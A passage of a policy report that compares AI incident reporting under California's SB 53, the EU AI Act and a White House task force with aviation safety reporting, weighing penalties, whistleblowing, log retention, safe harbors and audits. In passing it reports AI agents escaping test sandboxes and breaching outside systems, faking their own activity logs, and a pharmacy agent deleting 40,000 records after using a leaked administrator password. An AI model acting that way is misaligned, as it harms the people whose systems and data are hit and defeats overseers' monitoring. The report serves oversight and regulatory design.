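NASA's role also helps because, as Wei and Heim note, regulators may avoid asking for reports that could reflect badly on them, whereas an agency outside the regulatory system has less to fear from a long list of problems.

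### Just culture

The waiver reflects an idea known in aviation as just culture. EU law defines it as a culture that does not punish people for actions or decisions in line with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Suppose a mechanic fits the wrong bolt because two boxes look alike. Her employer should want to hear about the mistake and relabel the boxes. If she skips an inspection to go home early and signs the form anyway, she can't expect the same protection.

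The idea transfers easily to an AI developer. An engineer who accidentally leaves a test environment connected to the internet should be able to report it without fear for his job, but that protection should not cover an engineer who switches off a monitor because its alerts annoy him. The hard cases lie between these two, and staff will watch how their employer decides them.

Legal protection does not make everyone report. In an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, 84 per cent trusted their airline's just culture, yet 33 per cent admitted failing to report safety information or reporting less than they should. In an earlier survey of pilots based in Australia, 57 per cent trusted their airline's just culture and 53 per cent admitted under-reporting. European law guarantees just culture and Australian law did not, but the survey could not establish whether the law explains the difference.

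The incidents that get reported are a skewed sample. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from commercial pilots in Europe and found that the number of reports depended on the kind of mistake behind the incident. Opportunities to learn were scarcest for incidents caused by pilots' poor decisions, though confidential reporting helped. Pilots may find clumsy mistakes easier to admit than bad decisions, so an official who read only the voluntary reports could easily overestimate how often clumsy mistakes occur compared with bad decisions.

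### Has reporting made flying safer?

Most people in aviation think incident reporting has made flying safer. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) says voluntary reports have contributed significantly to US airlines' safety record by improving training, operations and maintenance, though the FAA runs or sponsors these programmes and so is not a neutral source. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) repeats the common view that shared databases deserve much of the credit for decades of progress, but it supports this by citing work by Sean McGregor that came from the effort to build a database of AI incidents.

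There is good evidence that reports lead to specific fixes. *Making Real Life Safety Improvements*, from the business aviation trade association NBAA, describes how the FAA renamed a navigation point called KLINE after reports that pilots and air traffic controllers were confusing it. The fix was cheap, and without the reports the problem might have come to light in a crash. Nobody can count the accidents the change prevented, though, and there may have been none.

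There is also evidence that reporting can be nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Bird strikes are a favourable case because they often leave a dent and several people may notice them. Even so, at least ten smaller systems added reports to the main one, which suggests that the high capture rate came from asking many kinds of people.

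Evidence on accidents themselves is much harder to interpret. ICAO's *Safety Report* (2021) covers scheduled flights by aircraft of more than 5.7 tonnes:

| Year | Departures (millions) | Accidents | Accidents per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 34.89 | 75 | 2.15 |
| 2017 | 36.50 | 88 | 2.41 |
| 2018 | 38.09 | 98 | 2.57 |
| 2019 | 38.79 | 114 | 2.94 |
| 2020 | 22.47 | 48 | 2.14 |

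The rate rose by 37 per cent between 2016 and 2019, although the reporting systems were mature throughout, and then fell during the pandemic year. It would be a mistake to attribute either change to reporting, and the same caution applies to the long decline in accidents since the 1970s. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. A later fall in such crashes could be due to the alarms, the reports or both.

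Even a very good programme's effect would be hard to detect in one airline's accident records. Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year and has 2.5 accidents per million flights, close to the world average for 2016 to 2019. It joins a reporting programme that prevents a fifth of its accidents, or one every two years. The yearly count varies by more than that through chance alone. Even if nothing else changed, researchers would need about 70 years of data from before the airline joined and another 70 from after to be reasonably confident of the improvement.

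Pooling all the world's flights would cut this to about two years on each side, but would leave no airlines outside the programme for comparison. A better design would compare airlines that joined at different times, since new equipment and rules tend to reach them all. It would still have to account for the possibility that careful airlines join first.

The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 shows how an incomplete report can keep others from learning from a near miss. On 28 October 2018, software on a new Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. The crew regained control with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit and landed safely. Their written report left out important details, including that a warning device had run for most of the flight. The next morning, another crew flew the same aircraft, met the same fault and crashed, killing all 189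 people on board. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual, so the first crew could hardly have identified the cause. Engineers at an AI developer often face the same difficulty when a model does something that nobody can explain.

This record gives reporting only moderate support on the evidence-of-benefit test. Reporting clearly reveals problems that officials can fix, and it probably saves lives, but no one can say how many.

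### What carries over

In aviation, operators must report a short list of recognisable events, while individuals may report anything else under protection through a separate channel. This supports the combination suggested earlier for AI of a short compulsory list and a voluntary channel. A compulsory list alone would miss anything odd that an engineer notices but that isn't on the list.

The separation of operators, regulators and investigators may be the most useful thing to copy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises an article on the AI Act by Michael Chatzipanagiotis, who argues for separating incident reporting from liability and creating independent investigators. Ansari adds that when these three roles aren't separate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

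| Role | US airlines | EU, frontier models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must report | The aircraft's operator | The model's provider | The frontier developer |
| Receives the report | NTSB | AI Office | Cal OES |
| Investigates | NTSB | The provider | The developer, if it chooses |
| Enforces the rules | FAA | AI Office | Attorney General |

In the EU, the body that receives a company's incident reports can also punish the company, an arrangement American pilots distrusted in 1975. California separates the two roles, though perhaps not deliberately. Neither has an independent investigator like the NTSB. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act makes providers investigate their own incidents, and that providers of AI systems have no specific duty to report what they find. The Code of Practice does ask its signatories for a root cause analysis, but each company analyzes its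 own failure and submits the analysis to its own supervisor.

TWA 514 also has a close parallel in AI. United knew about the dangerous approach, but TWA did not. Anthropic found its own models' intrusions only after OpenAI had disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, so one company's account of a failure led another to discover the same kind of failure. This is a single case, but it is better evidence that sharing incidents works in AI than any comparison with aircraft.

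Some writers would copy more from aviation. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group in which industry and government study safety data together. It also suggests a button in every AI product that sends unsafe or invented answers to the company and the new group. The group is a sensible idea, but the button would mostly collect complaints about wrong answers, because the public isn't trained to recognise safety problems, whereas nearly everyone who reports to NASA works in aviation.

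### Where the comparison breaks down

Airlines make tens of millions of similar flights a year, so a confusing name or a badly placed switch will cause mistakes by many crews, and their reports will show a pattern. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. A Mitiga co-founder counted about 30 disclosed AI cases in four months, while NASA receives some 270 aviation reports a day. With so few cases, officials will rarely have useful statistics and will have to learn by studying each case in detail.

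Anonymity would also protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots. Few readers could identify the pilot from a NASA report that an airliner lined up with the wrong runway at a busy airport. But if an agency reported that several hundred agents had left a test environment and attacked a site that hosts AI models, removing the developer's name would not hide its identity. The agency might have to hold such reports back until it could combine them with others, which would delay the warning.

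An airline may fly the same aircraft model for decades, so a lesson about its flaps stays useful for years. By contrast, Anthropic's four intrusions involved four different AI models, and a finding about one model's behaviour may be useless once the company replaces it. However, the lesson Anthropic drew in July was about its faulty test setup and applies to any model. Lessons about environments, permissions and procedures should last much longer than lessons about a particular model's behaviour.

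The reporters differ too. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, and the waiver protects that licence in exchange for information. An AI engineer has no licence to protect but may fear her employer, who may in turn fear fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, so an AI reporting system would need to offer each of them something different. Aviation also has unions that help run some of the FAA's programmes, while AI companies have almost none. Wei and Heim add that competition may discourage AI companies from sharing technical details, and that a regulator as close to its industry as the FAA would raise worries about whose interests it served.

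Even a fairly similar industry has struggled to copy aviation's reporting model. The US railway regulator based its own confidential reporting system on ASRS, and NASA runs both. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and that some later left because they thought the system ineffective. Railways have licensed staff, unions and a long history of accident investigation, so a purely voluntary scheme looks less likely to succeed in AI. Lawmakers could require developers to take part, which would be easier with five or ten companies than with 800.

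Because there are so few frontier developers, one official could also know the head of safety at each by name and have someone to call at any hour. AI developers can also keep better records than airlines could in 1974. A crash may kill the witnesses and destroy the evidence, but a developer can log every command an agent runs, provided it decides to before anything goes wrong.

The strength of the comparison with aviation depends on where the incident happens. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* points out that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, while people can apply AI to anything. *From Incidents to Insights* adds that databases of AI incidents span many industries and lack aviation's investigators. Both objections are strong for harm that reaches people through products, such as an insurer's assistant that wrongly refuses to pay for surgery.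 They are much weaker for incidents in developers' own tests, because a few companies run similar agents in similar sandboxes and have already made the same mistakes, so lawmakers who want to borrow from aviation should start with those incidents.

### How long aviation's lists took

Aviation's rules developed over more than sixty years and often changed after a disaster or a run of close calls, though they look settled today.

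| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1951 | ICAO adopts Annex 13, on accident investigation |
| 1967 | The NTSB begins work inside the US Department of Transportation |
| 1974 | TWA Flight 514 crashes |
| 1975 | The NTSB becomes independent, and the FAA starts a reporting programme |
| 1976 | NASA begins to run that programme as ASRS |
| 2003 | The EU adopts its first directive on reporting aviation incidents |
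| 2010 | The NTSB adds wrong-runway landings, lost cockpit displays and other events to its list |
| 2014 | The EU replaces the directive with Regulation 376/2014 |
| 2015 | The European Commission publishes the detailed list for that regulation |

Pilots had been landing on the wrong runway for decades before the NTSB decided in 2010 that these landings belonged on its list of reportable events. Displays that could all go blank at once, by contrast, became a serious concern only after screens replaced mechanical dials. An AI list will also need to add both long-known events and events created by new technology, and probably much sooner.

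Aviation officials learned what to put on their list by using a shorter one, so their sixty years of revision suggest starting AI reporting before AI is better understood. Revising the aviation lists is fairly easy because the NTSB can amend Part 830 itself, and the European Commission can amend its annexes without reopening the regulation. SB 53's four categories and the four harms in Article 3(49) of the AI Act are written into legislation, so a legislature has to act before either list can change as the NTSB's did in 2010.

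## Penalties, protection for reporters, and detecting a missing report

A pilot who promptly reports her own mistake to NASA can avoid a fine or suspension. An AI developer that reports an incident gets no such protection. It pays staff and lawyers to prepare the report, which may help people sue it. If it doesn't report, it faces a penalty only if somebody finds out.

### What silence costs

Under SB 53, a developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller developers must also report, but the penalty applies only to those above the act's $500 million revenue threshold. New York will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

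If a developer expects a 10 per cent chance that someone will discover its failure to report, California's maximum penalty amounts to an expected cost of $100,000. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than three minutes.

The EU's maximum fine is far higher. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, and a 10 per cent chance of paying it has an expected cost of €60 million.

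Developers deciding whether to report an incident have to consider more than fines, because a report can also lead to lawsuits. Hoefer observes that a candid report may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Legal experts cited in *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) say that one attack by a rogue agent could lead to claims against the company that built the agent, the company that deployed it and the company it breached. Nobody knows how many of these claims would succeed. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes a debate over whether to use the main US anti-hacking statute, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules or new legislation against developers, and warns that existing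 law may give no clear answer.

Suppose a report costs a developer 500,000 in staff and legal time and leads to an average of 2 million in claims. If the developer doesn't report and is found out, it pays the maximum fine and 4 million in claims, which are higher because concealment looks bad in court. The table uses these invented amounts and treats a dollar and a euro as equal.

| Developer | Maximum fine | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence at a 10% chance of discovery | Chance of discovery at which the two are equal |
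|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, any large developer | 1 million | 2.5 million | 0.5 million | 50% |
| EU, turnover of 400 million | 15 million | 2.5 million | 1.9 million | 13% |
| EU, turnover of 20 billion | 600 million | 2.5 million | 60.4 million | 0.4% |

In California, a developer's expected cost of staying silent is one fifth of the cost of reporting. In the EU, reporting would cost a large developer less than silence if it expected the maximum fine, but it has little reason to expect that. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and it must weigh their seriousness and duration. If it typically imposed 1 per cent of the maximum, the large developer's expected cost of silence would fall from about €60 million to €1 million, and reporting would cost more than silence, as in California. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers only on 2 August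 2026, so companies have almost no record from which to predict its behaviour.

A developer that has already missed the deadline has even less reason to come forward. SB 53's maximum penalty does not rise with delay, and filing a late report means admitting the violation. An engineer who finds an unreported incident from last year would have to persuade her company to admit to something that outsiders will probably never discover. A fine that started low and grew every week would give the company a reason to report even after missing the deadline.

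### How much goes unreported elsewhere

Nobody has measured how many reportable AI incidents stay hidden, so the 10 per cent chance of discovery is a guess. Medicine has better figures. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of harmful drug reactions never reached official reporting systems. The median was 94 per cent. For serious reactions, it was 80 per cent in general practice and 95 per cent in hospitals.

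Those figures mostly describe busy doctors who faced no real penalty and often could not tell whether the medicine had caused the symptom. A frontier developer has lawyers, automated monitors and far fewer events to consider, so it should report more reliably. But the studies show that an official count can miss almost all events even when most people aren't trying to hide anything.

Officials could estimate what share of AI intrusions goes unreported by comparing developers' reports with intrusions that others find. Suppose developers report 20 intrusions in a year, while victims and security researchers independently find 12, including 6 that developers reported. Developers reported half of the intrusions that outsiders found. If they also reported half of those that outsiders missed, the true total is about 40, and about 20 went unreported. This estimate is probably too low, because attacks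 that are easy to detect are more likely to appear on both lists, but it would still be a better guide than the number of reports alone.

### Who could notice

Victims are the most obvious source of information about an unreported incident. They have good reason to speak, but they may not know about it, and several organisations that AI models entered in 2026 never noticed. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, adds that independent researchers discovered some of that year's breakouts before the developers disclosed them.

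SB 53 also requires Cal OES to accept reports from the public, who are asked for the same four items as developers, including why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. An engineer at Hugging Face could have said when the attack on her servers began, but she could not have known whether the attacker was a model in a developer's internal test. A more useful public form would ask only for what a victim can see, such as times, network addresses and the files an intruder opened. Cal OES could then ask each frontier developer whether the activity was its own. There are so few developers that this would take an afternoon, and it would put any false denial on record.

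Employees are better placed to detect a missing report, because they may know of an incident that left no visible victim. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the AI law research institute LawAI, explains that the act protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her company failed to report a critical safety incident. The smaller group of staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents may also report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and brief the board every quarter.

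These rules could raise the chance of discovery considerably. If 20 people know about a hidden incident and each has a 2 per cent chance of telling the authorities within a year, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because this calculation assumes that the 20 decide independently. Colleagues who share a manager, own shares in the company and have all received the same legal advice that the event was not reportable will probably make similar choices.

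The protection also excludes contractors, which may be its most damaging gap. Frontier companies often hire contractors to attack their models in tests, so contractors may be the first to see a failure. If 8 of the 20 people who know are contractors and stay silent because the law does not protect them, the chance of discovery falls from 33 to about 22 per cent. Outside testing firms have no protection against retaliation either. Staff at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, would have risked losing a client by telling the state about the intrusions. Late amendments also narrowed eligibility among employees, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

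LawAI puts the penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, which is too small to deter a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit is the larger deterrent, because an employee who loses her job can sue for damages and the law shifts the burden of proof in her favour. However, she needs money and patience to pursue one.

SB 53's narrow definition of an incident weakens the protection further. According to Cal OES, the company had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach in July, so an engineer who had told California about it would have needed to show, for protection, that she reasonably believed the company did. A member of the safety team could instead have pointed to a catastrophic risk, but only if she had reasonable cause to believe that harm on the scale the statute requires could follow. LawAI worries that a threshold so high and so hard to calculate will discourage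 people from coming forward.

Auditors could look for missing reports without waiting for anyone to come forward. California removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. Six companies agreed to audits and third-party evaluations when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). But the accord is voluntary, and companies do not have to publish the results (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*). Scott Kupor, who helps lead the White House's AI task force, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Under that arrangement, an auditor who found a hidden incident would tell the directors, who could also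 decide not to report it.

### Keeping the evidence

Anyone who suspects that a developer failed to report an incident will need records, because an agent given the same task again may not repeat the behaviour. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which summarises a workshop in May 2026, describes this as one of the main obstacles to forensic work.

On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that arise while companies train or test advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. According to National Law Review, the ten practices ask organisations to:

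- keep time-stamped logs that nobody can quietly alter, detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions and reasoning
- preserve the model's weights, the test environment and any actions that the controls rejected
- prevent agents from reaching the monitors and logs
- have people verify key facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family
- notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target.

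The instruction to cross-check with another family of models makes sense because closely related models may miss the same problems. The other instructions address known failures, since agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of their own activity logs.

The practices ask organisations to preserve much of this evidence to the extent necessary to investigate an incident. An organisation that hasn't noticed an incident doesn't know there is anything to preserve. OpenAI took 54 days to document the Medicare breach internally, and Anthropic took more than six months to find the intrusion of January 2026. A company that routinely deleted its logs after 30 days would have found neither and had nothing to report. A fixed minimum retention period of one year would have preserved the evidence in both cases.

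A one-year rule is easy to apply to a company's own tests, which usually contain no customer data. It is much harder to apply to public products, because their logs include people's medical questions and private letters, and privacy law pushes companies to delete them. National Law Review advises companies to resolve this conflict between preserving evidence and minimising data before an incident occurs. Lawmakers could avoid most of the conflict by applying the rule to test runs first. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to examine whether its log-management guidance should cover model life-cycle events and data origins, so a more detailed standard may follow.

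### Tracing an agent to its developer

Even a victim with excellent logs may not know who was responsible for an attack. Hugging Face published an account of the attack on its systems, but the public did not learn whose agents were responsible until OpenAI identified them five days later. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the source of the agents might have remained unknown. GovAI therefore recommends that lawmakers require a more reliable way to connect an agent's actions to the company responsible.

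Developers could mark their test traffic so that others can identify its source, much as a number plate lets a witness identify a speeding car without preventing the speeding. A developer could send all test traffic through network addresses that it has registered with an authority, or attach a cryptographic signature to each request. An agent that steals a password to enter a system is unlikely to mark its own traffic, so the developer's network equipment would have to add the mark as the traffic leaves. This fails if the agent gets out by another route, for example by moving to somebody else's server.

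Organisations whose systems an agent uses can also help detect a missing report. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder points out that the federal practices recommend monitoring the model, its software, the host computer and the network, but omit the accounts and access keys through which an agent acts. He wants each agent to have its own short-lived credential, and he wants companies to check an agent's description of its own behaviour against the logs of the systems it used. A dishonest developer could not edit those logs, because they are outside its control. However, individual credentials would identify an agent only when it uses the accounts it was given.

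### Safe harbor

A safe harbor is a legal promise that an authority will not use a report, or will use it only in limited ways, against the company that sent it. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements to encourage candid and early reports. The promise could cover several things:

- the fine for the underlying failure, as in aviation's waiver of penalties
- the use of the report as evidence in a lawsuit
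- the publication of the report
- the discipline of the employee who made or admitted the mistake.

California could offer only part of this, because it can waive its own penalties but cannot bind the FTC, a Texas court or the European Commission. SB 53 mostly penalises failures to publish, report or follow a company's own safety plan, so the state has little to waive for the incident itself. The developer in the earlier example feared $2 million in claims from other people, and a waiver that did not affect those claims would barely change its decision.

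The next table compares ways of making the same developer report. As before, reporting costs it $500,000 in staff and legal time, plus any claims, and being caught not reporting costs it the fine plus $4 million.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None: $1 million fine, 10% chance of discovery | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Raise the fine to $21 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
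| Raise the chance of discovery to 50% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Safe harbor removes all claims that follow a report | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $5 million fine, 20% chance of discovery, and safe harbor halves the claims | $1.5 million | $1.8 million |

Three moderate changes together make reporting cheaper than not reporting, whereas any single change would have to be drastic just to make the developer indifferent between the two. Lawmakers therefore do not have to choose between protection and punishment.

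Critics object that a safe harbor would shield negligence. For example, a developer might leave its test network open to save money, and its agents might then steal a hospital's records. If it filed a frank report the next morning, it would pay no penalty, while a competitor that spent millions on isolation would get no reward. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy organisation EPIC makes a related complaint about a US Senate proposal. It asks why senators would limit major technology firms' liability, and the states' power to act against them, while AI is adding to the threats to people's data.

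Lawmakers can reduce this problem by protecting the report but not the underlying facts. The hospital could not quote the developer's report in court, but it could still prove the same negligence by demanding the logs and questioning the engineers. This protects the developer less, since the hospital may learn from the report where to look. Lawmakers can also set conditions on the protection, as aviation does, and exclude deliberate violations, gross negligence and late reports. Victims could keep their right to compensation even if the state gives up its fine.

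Another reply is that much of the negligence would go unpunished anyway. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, then for every ten incidents reported under a safe harbor, the state gives up one fine and learns about nine incidents it would have missed. The benefit shrinks as detection improves. If outsiders would have found seven of the ten, the state gives up seven fines to learn about three incidents. A safe harbor is therefore most valuable in the early years of a reporting system, before detection improves, and a pilot with an end date suits it better than a permanent exemption.

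### Threats in October, relief in November

The White House's Super Intelligence Force threatened developers and then, within weeks, discussed easing the legal risk for companies. President Trump announced the group on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. The group's October statement said that disclosure "is not optional". It also called disclosure a critical national security duty and told companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report. The group's leaders wrote that delayed notification "will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

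The statement does not work as a fixed rule because it has no precise list of events, no deadline beyond "immediately" and no stated penalty. A developer cannot calculate the expected penalty for not reporting when both the fine and the chance of discovery are unknown. It may still comply, because few companies want to anger the White House.

Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. It has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. Stan notes that its first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days after that meeting, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). "If your product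 does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites.

For now, any punishment would have to come from existing law. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that Kupor plans to work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC. It also reports that legal experts have doubts, because product-liability and anti-hacking laws were not written for AI models. These laws might punish a break-in but not a company's failure to report one.

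The group met again on 12 November, and news reports disagree about what it proposed. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report relaying Bloomberg, says officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. CNA instead describes options to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise says the group encouraged regulators to spare companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

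Relief for developers would be a safe harbor of the kind GovAI wants to pilot. Relief for victims would not change a developer's incentive to report, but a bank that no longer fears its regulator is more likely to report an intrusion, and its report could expose a developer that stayed silent. The accounts from CNA and Geller suggest that the relief is more likely meant for victims. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026) found no announced decision or timetable, and no indication of whether reporting would be voluntary.

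Victims could also soon lose some protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their networks defensively and share threat information without breaking wiretapping rules, but at the time of the meeting it was due to expire in December.

Emil Michael, who is designing the process by which developers will report, leads the group with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. Because the FTC is an enforcement agency, developers may be as wary of reporting to the group as pilots were of reporting to the FAA. A written promise about what the FTC may do with a report would help more than another demand for transparency.

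### Checking for reports that nobody sent

An official who receives no report is like a food inspector who suspects that a fridge broke down last Tuesday. The inspector can solve this by requiring a thermometer that records the temperature every hour and reading it on her next visit.

The equivalent for AI is a numbered file for each serious flag that a monitor raises, with the reviewer's decision and a link to the logs. Suppose a developer accumulates 1,000 such files in a year, and 5 of them describe incidents that it should have reported but didn't. An auditor who reads 200 files at random has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and would then read the remaining files. That exceeds the 50 per cent chance at which hiding an incident stopped being worthwhile in the California example, so the audit could make reporting worthwhile without a larger fine. If the developer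 hid only one incident, the auditor's chance of finding it would fall to 20 per cent.

If the files are numbered, a deleted one leaves a gap. The auditor would still depend on the monitor to flag violations and on staff to describe them honestly, so she would also need to compare some files with the raw logs. She could test the monitor by planting a few harmless violations and seeing whether they produce files. The record-keeping duty is fairly easy to check, because an inspector can pick any date and ask for its logs. California's SB 53 requires incident reports, which are the hardest part of the system to check. It does not require developers to keep logs of their agents or let auditors see them, and those duties would make it possible to check the reports.

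Legal privilege, the right to keep communications with one's lawyers confidential, could still undermine such a system. National Law Review notes that the federal practices do not address privilege, and it advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That is ordinary advice for a company that expects a lawsuit, but it could keep auditors from seeing the most useful account of an incident. A statute could prevent this by stating that logs, dates and the decision on each flag are business records that auditors may always read, while the lawyers' advice about them stays confidential.

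## What is done with reports, and whether reporting reduces harm

A report can prevent harm only if someone acts on it. Officials have a great deal of power to act on reports in the EU but very little in California, and neither jurisdiction requires them to find out what went wrong.

### What California does with a report

Developers file reports through a confidential online portal under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review every developer report and may review reports from the public, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

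SB 53 doesn't define "review". It sets no time limit for reading a report and doesn't let Cal OES demand logs or order a repair. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Victims, other developers and foreign governments are not on that list. Even if SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, California officials would have had no express permission to send the report to Services Australia.

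The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted the system to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". SB 53 provides for tracking these events but leaves the response to the developer and any agencies that receive a copy of the report.

The public will see very little of what developers report. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news site, noted that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, which is sensible while a report describes an unfixed weakness, but the exemption has no end date. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the Governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If it reviewed only two incidents in a year, a summary such as "two incidents, one injury" would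 keep both companies anonymous but teach other developers almost nothing.

The first yearly report may include fewer than two incident reports. Cal OES gives no count of reports on its portal page, and it concluded that SB 53 did not cover even the Hugging Face breach. If the yearly report shows zero, readers won't know whether no incidents occurred, none were reportable, or developers concealed them.

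California could also stop receiving reports if Cal OES uses its power to designate a federal law or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard would then count as complying with SB 53, even if that standard doesn't require reports to the state. Cal OES would still have to send the Legislature a yearly summary, but it might have few reports to summarize.

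Little is public about who reads the reports. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) lists 1,914 positions and $3 billion for Cal OES in the Governor's 2026–27 budget. However, $2.4 billion of that is for special programmes and grants, and the agency's divisions range from homeland security to the Seismic Safety Commission, so the totals don't show how many staff understand AI agents. At least one does, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there. California's Department of Justice, whose Attorney General enforces SB 53, asked for $4.3 million to carry out new legislative mandates, including SB 53, and expected to spend about $250,000 a year on consultants, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

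Singer and colleagues say that California's early choices, including how it sorts incident information, will shape its approach for years. An official who receives three reports in a week must decide which to read first and whom to call, and the statute gives no guidance on either.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a provider. If those are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model, appoint independent experts and obtain access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

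These powers are useful after an incident because officials can start with a report that has few details and ask for more. They are less useful for a model that customers cannot buy. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so there was no product to recall.

The Commission may use these powers but does not have to. GovAI points out that the EU regime requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons across the industry. OpenAI's notification of the Hugging Face breach is the clearest public example of a report reaching EU authorities, but the notification alone does not show whether officials asked for logs, tested a model or requested a fix.

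The AI Office appears to have more relevant expertise than Cal OES. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, though many work on research funding and general policy. METR also gives the office technical support, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. All three may have contributed when the pharmacy agent deleted 40,000 customers' prescription records. Its training may have rewarded finishing a task more than staying within its permissions (a system factor). Somebody left an administrator's password in an old document (a contextual factor). The agent may also have misread "free up storage space" as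 permission to delete anything (a cognitive error). The paper uses "cognitive error" for observable mistakes and doesn't claim that agents think as people do.

Each cause needs a different fix from a different company, so an investigator has to know which cause led to the incident. The table shows what Ezell and colleagues would put in an incident report and what they would have companies keep for investigators. For each kind of information, it gives a question from the pharmacy case that the information could answer.

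| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs or their non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times | What did the agent read just before it deleted the records? |
| System documentation | Exact version, public documents, non-sensitive settings | Training details and a log of changes | Did a recent update make the agent bolder? |
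| Tools | Each tool, its version and what it allows | Every action tried, the result and how the agent got access | Why did the old password still work? |
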